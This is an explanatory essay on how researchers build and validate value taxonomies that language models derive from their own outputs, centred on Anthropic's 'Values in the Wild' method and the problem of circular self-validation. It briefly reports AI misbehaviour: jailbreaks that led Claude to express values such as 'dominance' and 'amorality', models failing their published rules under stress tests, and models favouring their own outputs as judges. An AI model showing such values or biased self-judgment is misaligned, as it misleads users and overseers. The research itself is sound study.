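# Validating value taxonomies that language models induce from their own judgments

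## Values, categories and alignment data

A value taxonomy is a set of categories for the considerations that guide a choice, such as honesty, caution or efficiency, usually arranged in levels from specific to broad. Researchers use value taxonomies to describe what a large language model's responses favour and what its training data reward. People built the older, human-derived taxonomies from theory, surveys and reading. In a newer, model-induced taxonomy, a language model proposes the categories, and often the same model then sorts text into them and judges whether the sorting is right. Validating such a taxonomy means finding out whether its categories correspond to features of the text or only reflect one model's habits of description.

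### From a response to a label

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, which develops Claude, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the values an AI assistant expresses, even when its replies don't name them. The researchers gave the model whole conversations and told it to look for what the assistant promoted, especially where it had discretion, and to sum up each value in one to four words. In the paper's example, a worker complains about a mismatched role and the assistant suggests reshaping it, which counts as "personal agency". If the assistant had presented the mismatch as a chance to build new skills, the label would have been "professional growth".

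That step leaves a lot of room for interpretation. "Initiative" or "pragmatism" would fit the same advice, and a union organiser might say that the advice leaves the worker to fix the employer's mistake. The label is based on the fact that the assistant could have said something else. Huang and colleagues borrow this idea from revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer people's priorities from their choices. *Values in the wild*, Anthropic's plain-language summary of the study, gives a simpler example, in which an assistant helping with an apology email can emphasise either accountability or reputation management.

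A value is a consideration about what is good or important that guides a response or choice. The idea owes much to Milton Rokeach, who in 1973 defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of acting, or one end-state of existence, is preferable to its opposite (quoted in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society). eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *6.1 Values* explains that people use such beliefs as standards for choosing their own behaviour and judging other people's. Huang and colleagues also treat values as standards, but their definition doesn't require belief. They count any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question, so a coder can label a reply without deciding whether Claude believes anything. This scope leads to some odd cases. If a user asks for a prayer, religious devotion guides the text and so meets the definition, but the researchers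 doubted that anyone could say Claude "holds" that value.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) defines values more formally. Given a scenario $d$ and a pair of possible actions $A = \{a_1, a_2\}$, a value is a function $V$ that returns the action it recommends, $V(d, A) \in A$. Two values conflict in a scenario when $v_1(d, A) \neq v_2(d, A)$. Under this definition, two labels that recommend the same action in every scenario name the same value. "Personal agency" and "professional growth" are distinct only because they recommend different actions in some scenarios.

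Thousands of loose labels are of little use until someone groups and defines them. A codebook is a written document that defines each category and states when it applies and when it does not. The person or model that assigns the categories is the coder, and the piece of text that receives them, such as one response or one conversation, is the coding unit. The labelling prompt in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) is a small codebook. It gives a model definitions of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory and has it rate from 1 to 6 how far a text reflects each. The prompt tells the model to consider only the text's recommendations, actions, tradeoffs and reasoning, and to ignore mere mentions of words like "benevolence" or "security". Such rules matter because, as Pita (2026) points out in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, a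 coder who receives only a category's name will rely on whatever they already associate with it.

### What the labels are for

Much of the text that researchers label in this way is alignment data, which consists of the prompts, responses and preference judgments that developers use to train or evaluate a model's behaviour. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data stand in for an exact formula for what people want from a chatbot, which nobody can write down. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe the usual record as a prompt, often from a person; two responses, usually from models; and a mark for the response that a judge, usually human, preferred. The record does not include the reason for the preference, which value labels are meant to supply.

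Researchers can use labels to audit preference data. Movva and colleagues examined seven preference datasets and found that in one of them, an emphasis on sustainability cut a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggested that this was because sustainability had nothing to do with the prompts. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Labels can also guide repairs to the data. In data from LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbot answers, the same researchers found a strong preference against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. They reversed the votes on the 1,000 clearest examples and used the altered data to train a reward model, which predicts human preferences. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where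 guessing would give 25%.

Liu and colleagues used labels to select training pairs. They started from 66 values in the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and searched existing public preference datasets for pairs in which one response was clearly closer to a given value. They were able to assemble 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values, but the datasets had too few for the other 17. They also used the value list to write 11,188 evaluation scenarios in which two values would lead to different actions.

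Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values in the Anthropic study. They had models write user requests that force a tradeoff between the two values in a pair, then compared how twelve models answered. Claude models tended to favor ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini emotional depth, and the OpenAI and xAI models efficiency.

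All these results depend on where someone drew the lines between categories. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 preferences from a widely used Anthropic dataset into seven categories. They assigned 2,403 (37%) to Information Seeking, 1,999 (31%) to Wisdom/Knowledge, 619 to Duty/Accountability, 495 to Civility/Tolerance, 396 to Empathy & Helpfulness, 386 to Well-being/Peace and 203 (about 3%) to Justice/Human & Animal Rights. They concluded that prosocial and civic values are scarce.

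Merging those last four categories into one called "care for others" would create a category with 1,480 preferences, or 22.8%. It would rank third, with more than twice the count of Duty/Accountability, although no preference would have changed its content. Splitting a category can lower its rank. Obi and colleagues describe Information Seeking as covering personal, professional, navigational and practical needs. If those four were separate and of equal size (they surely are not), each would hold about 600 preferences, fewer than Duty/Accountability, and the merged category would rank second. The ranking of individual categories therefore depends on how they are drawn, but under any such redrawing, the preferences now in the two information categories would still make up 68% of the data.

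### Sources of categories and jobs for a model

Categories can come from theory, human coding or a model's proposals. The labelling prompt above uses categories from Schwartz's theory. In human coding, people read material and group what they find. Obi and colleagues built their seven categories this way, by assigning values to journal articles in philosophy and related fields and sorting the results. The appeal of using a model's proposals is mostly practical. *FaST* (2025), which presents a method for personalising models, describes hiring a domain expert to name the dimensions on which responses differ as potentially "costly and cumbersome". The method instead puts a whole questionnaire into a prompt and has GPT-4o list the dimensions.

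A model can propose the categories, apply them to text, or check the result. Huang and colleagues used Claude models for most of the proposing and labeling, while people edited the category names and reviewed a sample of the labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an early case, uses models to derive written principles from preference data and AI annotators to evaluate those principles. Other designs divide the work among several models. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), seven models vote on where a value belongs in a hierarchy, and a separate step weighs their votes against the category definitions.

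The model may also have written the text under study, which risks self-preference, a model's tendency to judge its own outputs, or those of closely related models, more favourably. *Same question, different history* (2026), which studies how models assign credit between nations, guards against this by using coders from two developers. GPT-4o mini supplies the codes for every other model's responses, and a Gemini model supplies them for GPT-4o mini's.

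In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of twelve models, Claude models extracted the values from Claude conversations. Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote the scoring rubrics and named the values that set each model apart. The researchers then matched those values to 26 categories from the earlier Claude-derived taxonomy. Claude models therefore produced or processed a good deal of the evidence that Claude models favour ethical responsibility, though the finding may well be true.

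### Circular and idiosyncratic taxonomies

A taxonomy that a model induces from its own judgments can have two problems, which people often confuse. It is *circular* if its only support comes from the judgments that produced it. For example, a model might read a set of replies, propose the category "personal agency", assign some replies to it and then, when asked to check, confirm that they belong there. The confirmation repeats the first judgment, so it adds almost no evidence. A taxonomy is *idiosyncratic* if another model, prompt or sample would have produced a different one.

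A taxonomy can be circular or idiosyncratic without being both. Suppose five models from five companies all propose the category "personal agency" and approve of the resulting labels. The category is not specific to one model, but it is still circular if nobody has compared it with anything besides those models' opinions. Now suppose a strange set of categories appears with only one prompt, but predicts well how a model will behave after training. That taxonomy has outside support but is still idiosyncratic, because it is one of several usable ways to divide the material. To address circularity, researchers need evidence that the proposing model did not supply. To address idiosyncrasy, they need to repeat the procedure with a different model, prompt or sample.

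Huang and colleagues acknowledge the first danger. Claude's training stresses helpfulness, so Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour, and "helpfulness" did top their list, at 23.4% of conversations. A helpful assistant and a coder primed to see helpfulness would both produce that figure. (The researchers add, fairly, that Claude may also be better placed than an outsider to recognise the principles behind Claude's replies.)

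Pita illustrates the second danger with two studies that used GPT-4 to label moral categories in online comments. In one, researchers asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question for each category, and it found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as "authority". In the other, GPT-4 saw all the categories at once and overused the label, so that fewer than one in five of its "authority" codes were right. Both studies used a fixed list of categories, and a model that also writes the list can vary in more ways.

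### Reliability and validity

Coding is reliable when coders who work separately assign the same categories, or when one coder assigns the same categories on a second pass. A category is valid to the degree that it captures what it is said to capture. The Obi audit shows how coding can be reliable even when the categories have little validity.

Before the main labelling, Obi and colleagues had five annotators each code the same 200 preferences. They reached a high Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yet several preferences labelled Civility/Tolerance had a winning response that was itself antisocial. In one, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant goes along with a proposal to redefine the word. Five careful annotators could all file this exchange under civility because that is its topic,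 even though civility did not guide the reply. If the category is meant to count responses that express a value, the label is wrong, and even perfect agreement would not make it right. The 495 Civility/Tolerance preferences therefore include some that would teach a model the opposite of civility.

A model can judge texts more consistently than people do without judging them more validly. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had one model score 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explainability. Five separate runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations above 0.99. But the scores correlated at only 0.03 to 0.18 with the same organisations' answers to survey questions on the three topics. The model rated how prominent a concern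 was in a public document, while the survey recorded how strongly the respondent reported feeling it, and business associations in particular sounded more worried in public. The scores may therefore be a decent measure of public rhetoric, but they fail as a measure of reported attitudes. Running the model more times could not have revealed this failure.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes convergent validity (the labels correlate with other valid labels of related concepts), predictive validity (the labels predict relevant related concepts) and discriminant validity, which fails when labels pick up something they should not. To test the predictive validity of a "personal agency" label, a researcher might check whether it forecasts what the assistant advises the next unhappy worker. To test its discriminant validity, the researcher might check whether it merely tracks how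 often the word "you" appears.

Agreement with human coders is the most common evidence of validity, but it is weaker than it looks because people and models can make the same mistake. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from speed-dating transcripts. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both had treated negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. Agreement can also depend on which humans are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares one automated judge with two panels of annotators who rated the same items. Each panel's average ratings were reliable, at 0.79 and 0.83, yet the judge looked strongly validated against one panel while its scores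 were uncorrelated with the other panel's ratings.

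## How a model builds a value taxonomy from its own outputs

The choices made in building a taxonomy limit what these checks can find. The study by Huang and colleagues is a good example because they describe their method in detail and several later taxonomies start from their list. They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week of Claude.ai traffic in February 2025 and arrived at 3,307 value labels under five headings.

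### From conversations to labels

The researchers first had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate each conversation on a four-level scale from purely objective to purely subjective. Their examples were "What's the capital of France?" for level 1, "Debug this function" for level 2, "Plan a 2-week Italy itinerary" for level 3 and "Should I become a vegetarian?" for level 4. They kept only levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations (44% of the sample).

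The filter was meant to remove exchanges that were unlikely to show value judgments. But the researchers also put a question about the symptoms of diabetes at level 2, so the taxonomy left out any caution or reassurance in Claude's answers to such questions. Some exchanges with little value content still passed the filter. In one of the paper's worked examples, taken from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, a user asks for shorter product titles for plastic chilis and fake pudding cups. The labels for this exchange were "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence".

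Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the remaining conversations. For each one, it wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and listed the values the assistant had shown, or wrote "none". The prompt contained no definitions, no list of values and no limit on how many the model could name. The model found four values per conversation on average, and none in only 1.4% of conversations. In another worked example, a user presses the assistant to declare currency trading forbidden under Islamic law, and the assistant keeps referring the user to scholars. The labels were "epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality, deference to expertise".

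To protect privacy, no person read the conversations, and the researchers removed labels that appeared in only one or a few of them. Even without these labels, three quarters of the values each occur less than 0.04% of the time, while the five most common (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness) together account for nearly 24% of all occurrences.

### From labels to a tree

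To sort the labels, the researchers first ran them through a sentence-embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then applied k-means clustering. This algorithm places $k$ centre points among the labels, assigns each label to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its labels, and repeats until little changes. In symbols, it looks for groups $S_1, \dots, S_k$ with averages $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ that make this sum small:

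$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x \in S_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

These groups are only batches, not the value categories. The method comes from *Clio* (2024), the paper on Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations without exposing private information. *Clio* uses k-means to divide the items into neighbourhoods of about 40 because the full list may be too long for Claude to take in at once. At that size, 3,307 values would make about 83 neighbourhoods.

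A language model does the rest, in four steps:

1. It reads one neighbourhood, along with the nearest items outside it, and drafts broader categories that could hold them. The outside items are there so that a group of labels on the border between two neighbourhoods is neither missed nor counted twice.
2. It merges duplicate drafts from different neighbourhoods into one list. Huang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku for this.
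3. It takes the labels one at a time and picks a parent category for each. The software shuffles the list of parents, so that no category gains from its place in the order.
4. It writes a new name and description for each parent, based on the labels that ended up there.

The new categories then go through the same steps as the labels, repeating up to the top level. At the end, people reviewed every category and rewrote names and descriptions they found unclear, wordy or inaccurate.

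Step 3 matters most for the final figures. The prompt in *Clio* requires the model to choose exactly one parent, even when several would fit. "Transparency" could reasonably count as an epistemic, a social or a protective value. It appears in 17.4% of conversations, and a conversation has four values on average, so it makes up a little over 4% of all value occurrences. The Epistemic category has 22.2% and the Social category 21.4%. The model's choice of parent for "transparency" could therefore determine which of these two categories ranks second.

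Other designs relax this rule. In *VALUEFLOW*, models placing a value in an existing hierarchy can answer "None" if it fits no narrower category. The step that weighs their votes can also assign a value to several categories.

The procedure as described also gives every label the same weight, regardless of frequency. In the clustering, "helpfulness", the most common label, counts as much as a label found in 0.01% of conversations. A part of the tree can therefore have many branches because Claude used many phrases for similar values, even if those values rarely came up.

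### How many categories there are

People chose the number of top categories (five) and the number of levels (four, counting the labels themselves). A formula then sets a target for the levels in between, so that each level shrinks by the same factor:

$$r = \left(\frac{T}{B}\right)^{1/(L-1)}, \qquad n_l = B\,r^{\,l}$$

Here $B$ is the number of labels at the bottom, $T$ the desired number of categories at the top, $L$ the number of levels, $r$ the factor, and $n_l$ the target number of categories at the $l$-th level above the labels. With 3,307 labels, five top categories and four levels, $r = (5/3307)^{1/3} \approx 0.115$. That gives about 380 categories at the first level above the labels, 44 at the next and 5 at the top.

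Huang and colleagues report 266 and 26 categories for the two middle levels, about 70% and 60% of those targets. The formula would give each category about 8.7 members at every level, but the averages in the reported tree are 12.4, 10.2 and 5.2 from the bottom up. The prompts in *Clio* let the model return between half and one and a half times the target number, and both counts fall within that range. Huang and colleagues don't comment on the difference.

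In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to different material. They took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and had GPT-4o name the one core value behind each of the two options, which produced 2,288 distinct labels. They asked for four top categories. Their first level also had far fewer categories than the formula gave, and they report merging categories with identical or very similar names.

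| Level | Huang and colleagues: formula | Huang and colleagues: reported | Chen and colleagues: formula | Chen and colleagues: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 3,307 | 3,307 | 2,288 | 2,288 |
| First level | 380 | 266 | 276 | 175 |
| Second level | 44 | 26 | 33 | 33 |
| Top | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Chen and colleagues say they adopted the earlier algorithm, but the two projects differ in how they assign labels to categories. In the Anthropic study, a language model makes the assignments. Chen and colleagues, as they describe it, use the k-means groups themselves as the categories, and GPT-4o only names them. The embeddings therefore determine that "Perseverance in Love" belongs with other labels under "Loyalty in Relationship", which in turn falls under "Commitment" and then "Benevolence & Connection".

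In both studies the researchers chose the number of top categories, so it can't be evidence about how many basic kinds of value there are. If Huang and colleagues had asked for eight top categories, the formula would have given about 444 and 60 categories in the middle levels. With five top categories but only three levels, it would have given a single middle level of about 129 categories. Chen and colleagues point out that their four top categories match the four higher-order groups in Schwartz's theory of human values. They chose the number four themselves, though the match in content may be informative.

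### Who decided what

The table below sets out the decisions behind the Anthropic taxonomy. "Models" includes the embedding model and the clustering algorithm as well as Claude.

| Stage | What people decided | What models decided |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The week, the product (Claude.ai Free and Pro) and the sample size | Nothing |
| Subjectivity filter | The four levels, the examples for each and the cut-off | The level of each conversation |
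| Definition of a value | That any normative consideration counts, that implied values count, and that routine helpfulness counts | Nothing |
| Labelling | The prompt, the limit of one to four words, the whole conversation as the coding unit and the removal of rare labels | Which values each conversation shows, how many there are and what to call them |
| Grouping | The algorithm, the embedding model, the five top categories and the four levels | Which labels are close in meaning, which categories to propose, which to merge, the parent of each label, and the draft names and descriptions |
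| Editing | The final names and descriptions | Nothing |

People wrote all the rules, but a model proposed every category and chose its members. The human editing at the end was a limited safeguard against bad choices. Nobody had read the conversations, so the editors could tell whether a category's name fit its labels, but not whether the labels fit the conversations. Six reviewers did check labels against text, but on a separate set of 80 conversations. The reported edits also changed only names and descriptions, not category membership.

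Some of the human decisions had large effects. The reviewers had trouble telling ordinary helpfulness from cases where the assistant went out of its way to help. The researchers considered leaving out such baseline values but kept them because service values are a large part of what the assistant expresses. They also ran a second prompt that counted only values the assistant stated outright and excluded the politeness and professionalism expected of any assistant. Prominent values then included "intellectual honesty" (2.6%), "harm prevention" (0.9%) and "epistemic humility" (0.8%). Claude comes across mainly as a competent professional under the first prompt and as a cautious, scrupulous adviser under the second.

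The definition also makes it hard to compare Claude with its users. For users, the researchers counted only explicitly stated values, again for privacy. They found 1.48 values per conversation and none in 54.9% of conversations. They expected a gap between Claude and its users because the two prompts measure different things.

### What a short label leaves out

After a conversation is reduced to a few labels, the clustering can use only the wording of those labels. "Authenticity" was the value users expressed most often, and it came up most in writing marketing content, writing fiction and preparing career materials. A marketer who wants copy to sound authentic and someone who wants to live authentically would get the same label. "Creative freedom" has a similar problem. Claude was unusually likely both to resist it and to support it strongly. The researchers suggest that context explains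 this, since a user might invoke creative freedom to get violent content or while planning a more fulfilling career.

The labels are also in English, whatever the language of the conversation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this could underrepresent the perspectives of other cultures. A concept with no close English equivalent is labeled with the nearest English phrase, and the embedding model then represents it as nearly synonymous with everything else described that way.

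Text that Claude writes on request, such as the prayer mentioned earlier, poses a harder problem, because the study counts the values that guide the writing as the AI's own. The reviewers found the distinction between carrying out a request and endorsing its content fairly clear for short stories, but unclear for marketing copy and other writing meant for real-world use. The problem may also affect comparisons between models. In creative-writing tasks, the most frequent values for Claude 3 Opus were "authenticity" and "emotional authenticity", which could describe the model's priorities or the stories users wanted.

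In the prompt for stated values, the researchers told Claude to ignore text that is only as value-laden as the user's directions require. In the prompt for users' values, they excluded text that users had shared but not written. The main prompt, which produced the 3,307 labels, has no such exclusion. Adding one would have lost some information because, as the researchers note, a model's willingness to write something reveals a little about its values. They could have kept that information by labelling commissioned text separately.

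### Grouping values by something other than their names

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, groups values by whether they occur in the same conversations. This can separate labels with similar meanings, since they don't necessarily appear together. The researchers merged the 3,307 labels by hand into 339 and had Claude mark each one as present or absent in 309,815 new conversations. Dimensionality reduction, which replaces many related variables with a few combined ones, then produced four axes, including warmth versus rigor. A value can contribute to more than one axis. For example, "transparency" is among the strongest contributors to the rigor end of one axis and the candor end of another. The researchers also adjusted for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed, which should reduce the problem of commissioned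 text.

This approach has two limitations. The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values across conversations. And because Claude labels its own replies, an axis that groups warmth with encouragement could reflect either replies that combine the two or Claude's tendency as a coder to tick "encouragement" whenever it has ticked "warmth".

Liu and colleagues group values by a model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. For each value, they have a model write responses that support it and responses that oppose it. The value's vector $v_i$ is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. The distance between two values is $1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)$, which is small when their vectors point in similar directions. They applied the method to the 266 first-level categories from the Anthropic study, using the open-weight model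 Olmo. They clustered the vectors with k-medoids, which is similar to k-means but uses an actual member of each group as its centre. They set the number of groups to four and described them as attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity.

Since the vectors come from examples of behaviour, two values with similar names can end up far apart. But a model writes the examples, so they reflect its own idea of what each value looks like in practice. If it writes stereotyped examples of "stewardship", the vector will represent the stereotype. A grouping based on activations is also harder for readers to dispute than one based on labels, which anyone can read.

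Researchers can also skip induction and start from published principles. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) uses 16 value classes inspired by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, OpenAI's Model Spec and theories of human values. The classes include privacy, creativity and care. *ABench* (2026) takes its 16 core values, including harmony, dedication and civility, from official frameworks and sociological literature, and divides them into 158 narrower values. Researchers can easily trace such a list to its sources, but they can't use it to find values that the sources left out.

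Published principles also reflect the people who wrote them. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude's answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey with data from 90 countries, and found that they most resembled answers from Northern European and English-speaking countries. This is consistent with the worry that a constitution carries its authors' culture into the model, but the training data could have the same effect.

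Turning a document into usable categories involves further selection. Liu and colleagues started with 211 values from Anthropic's constitution and narrowed them to 66. They used a model to keep only values that were concrete, presented a clear contrast and could be evaluated in a single episode, then reviewed the rest by hand and removed duplicates. A commitment that shows only over many conversations, such as treating different users consistently, would have trouble passing that filter.

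Taxonomies that differ in method can still share a starting point. *Claude's values across models and languages* and the activation-based grouping both begin with labels or categories from the 2025 study. So does *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which reduces the earlier taxonomy to 48 values to study how models argue about who is at fault in a dilemma. That paper cautions that the taxonomy captures values from assistant-style chats with one family of models. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no phrase for some value in February 2025, or if hardly any users prompted it to express that value that week, the value is probably missing from all of these taxonomies, and agreement among them would not reveal the gap.

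## Where the process is circular and how to test for harm

Taxonomies that share a starting point are one case of a wider problem, in which a model's judgments are later used as evidence that those judgments were right. This can happen in four ways. A model can find in its replies the values that its developer trained it to show and name. It can propose categories, apply them and then check its own work. Another model can learn its value vocabulary from training data. And its labels can be used to select the training data for the next model, which may then seem to confirm the labels.

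### Reading its own replies

Anthropic trained Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Huang and colleagues found that many values in their taxonomy fit under those three headings. They matched "accessibility" to helpfulness, "elderly welfare" to harmlessness and "historical accuracy" to honesty, and took the fit as a sign that the system generally behaves as intended. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies in 91% of the sampled conversations and also named the values. As with the high count for "helpfulness", the fit could come from how the model behaves, the words it uses to name values, or both. The headings are also so broad that the values of any decent hospital or law firm would fit under them.

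Despite this loop, Claude can still detect values it isn't supposed to have. It reported "sexual exploitation", "dominance" and "amorality", each in fewer than 0.16% of conversations. These labels led the researchers to possible jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), which they passed to Anthropic's safety teams. Any bias is more likely to affect borderline cases, such as whether an obliging reply shows "helpfulness" or "deference".

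### Checking its own categories

Huang and colleagues had six human reviewers, rather than Claude, check the assistant's value labels. The reviewers accepted the labels in 98.8% of cases, but they could see the model's labels and reasoning. They were instructed to think of the values they would have named, then judge whether the model's list covered them and whether its reasoning read too much or too little into the conversation. Someone who sees "epistemic humility" beside a cautious answer may well accept it, even if they would have written "evasiveness" themselves. The 98.8% shows that the labels were plausible to people who had already seen them, which is a weaker result than people choosing the same labels unaided.

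### Passing on a vocabulary

The best-documented case of a vocabulary passing between models starts with GPT-4. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) collected 31,000 short situations that people had typed into the demo of Delphi, an earlier moral-judgment model. For each situation, GPT-4 listed relevant values, rights and duties, marked whether each one supported or opposed the action, and explained why. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries. About 98,000 of them are values, but only 4,200 of those are distinct.

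The researchers then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, to produce such lists itself. Given "Gambling with my boss", Kaleido lists professionalism, loyalty and financial well-being as reasons against and personal enjoyment as a reason in favour. It also judges whether a given value is relevant to a situation. Its positive training examples for this were the values GPT-4 had listed for the situation, and its negative examples were values GPT-4 had listed for other situations. If GPT-4 omitted a relevant value, such as fairness in the gambling case, that value could therefore appear among the negative examples and train Kaleido to judge it irrelevant there.

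Two years later, *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Kaleido to name the values in text written by language models. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had another model measure those values in 33 language models, each run with 21 prompts designed to bring out different values. A statistical analysis reduced the measurements to five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. GPT-4's 2023 judgments about what counts as a value therefore helped determine the terms used to describe the 33 models.

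Kaleido's vocabulary comes from GPT-4's lists in ValuePrism, and Ye and colleagues cite checks of those lists as evidence that Kaleido's lists are good and comprehensive. Sorensen and colleagues had three annotators check each entry in a tenth of ValuePrism. All three approved 91% of the entries, and annotators suggested a missing consideration only 0.35% of the time. Kaleido's lists may be as good, since crowdworkers preferred the lists from its larger versions to GPT-4's. Still, the annotators judged GPT-4's lists about situations that people had described, while Ye and colleagues applied Kaleido to statements extracted from the output of language models.

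### Selecting the next model's training data

Kaleido was trained on another model's value labels. Liu and colleagues went further and trained general-purpose models towards single values. Besides selecting existing preference pairs, they generated 5,000 prompts for each value, steered a model's answers towards that value and kept only the answers that passed a filter for it. A language model then scored how far the trained models' actions followed the value. If the filter and the scorer both wrongly counted frequent apologies as humility, the trained model would apologise more, its humility score would rise, and the training would look successful.

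Zhang and colleagues used the 3,307 values from the Anthropic conversation study for testing, but did not train on the study's categories. Two Claude models and OpenAI's o3 turned pairs of values into more than 410,000 user requests. The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules, using the majority verdict of three judge models from different developers. All five models failed on 5.1% of the requests where they had disagreed strongly, compared with 1.1% of requests chosen at random.

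This kind of reuse is fairly safe. Even a badly named value can lead to a request that exposes a contradiction in the rules, which anyone can confirm by reading them. The process would become circular if OpenAI rewrote its rules around these requests, trained a model on them and then used the same value list to show that the model had improved.

### Can a source vouch for itself?

Philosophers have long discussed the same problem with the senses. People trust their eyes partly because their eyes have usually been right, but they found that out by looking. William Alston named the problem in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). The argument infers that perception is reliable from particular observations, and anyone who accepts those observations is already relying on perception. It isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because its conclusion isn't among its premises. Alston held that such an argument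 can still justify its conclusion, provided perception is in fact reliable. In *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), however, he conceded that this doesn't help to tell good sources from bad ones, since a fortune-teller could consult a crystal ball to confirm the crystal ball's record.

Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) gives a more mundane example. Roxanne has a fuel gauge that works, though she has never checked it. Each time it reads "full", she notes that the tank is full, with only the gauge as evidence, and counts this as a match. After many matches, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel calls this bootstrapping and argues that it can't give her knowledge. His target was reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief from a reliable source, because every step of her reasoning seems acceptable under it. A model that confirms its own labels produces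 the same kind of record.

Michael Bergmann takes a more lenient view in *Epistemic Circularity: Malignant and Benign* (2004). He argues that relying on a source to support itself is harmful when a person already doubts the source or is seriously asking whether to trust it, but can be acceptable otherwise. Using a model's judgment to validate its own taxonomy is harmful by this standard, because a researcher who sets out to validate the taxonomy is asking whether to trust that judgment.

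A little probability shows how much a check is worth. Let $a$ be the chance that a checker approves a label that is right, and $b$ the chance that it approves one that is wrong. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{approved})}=\frac{a}{b}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose 70% of the labels are right. A model that checks its own work might approve 95% of the right labels and 90% of the wrong ones, so an approved label would have a 71% chance of being right. If a more independent checker approved 95% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones, the chance would be 88%. Roxanne's procedure approves everything, right or wrong ($a = b = 1$), so its approval doesn't change the chance of being right. Researchers can't infer $b$, the share of wrong labels approved, from a high approval rate alone. They have to show the checker labels that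 they know are wrong.

### Which claims the circle damages

The damage also depends on what researchers use the taxonomy to claim. If they claim that Claude groups "transparency" with "accuracy" rather than with "kindness", Claude's sorting is the behaviour under study, so it makes little sense to object that Claude did the sorting. Psychologists likewise ask people to sort cards to learn how they group ideas. Researchers still need to show that Claude sorts the same way on another day and under another prompt, and that the grouping doesn't come from the embedding model or the clustering. Even then, the way a model sorts the names of values may differ from the way those values interact in its behaviour.

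The claim that 23.4% of conversations show helpfulness relies on Claude's judgments, so Claude's possible bias towards finding helpfulness matters a great deal. Circularity is an even bigger problem for claims about which values matter to people. ValuePrism can show what GPT-4 considers relevant to gambling with one's boss, but finding out whether people weigh those things, or something GPT-4 never mentions, requires evidence from people. Sorensen and colleagues surveyed people, including 613 annotators from varied backgrounds, and found no significant differences between groups in how they responded to the lists. This is useful outside evidence about the values GPT-4 listed, but weaker evidence about the ones it left out.

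### Starting in a circle and getting out

Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), offers a more hopeful view. To check that a thermometer's liquid expands evenly with temperature, early scientists needed to know the temperature already, and they had no other instrument to measure it. They started with sensations of hot and cold, built devices that mostly agreed with them, and then used the devices to correct them. Lukewarm water, for example, feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, and people came to trust the thermometer over the hand. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage relies on the previous one but can also correct it.

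Correction was possible because the instruments could give different readings. In the 1840s, Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type that differed in construction, which let him rule out inconsistent types without knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed close together, so he preferred air.

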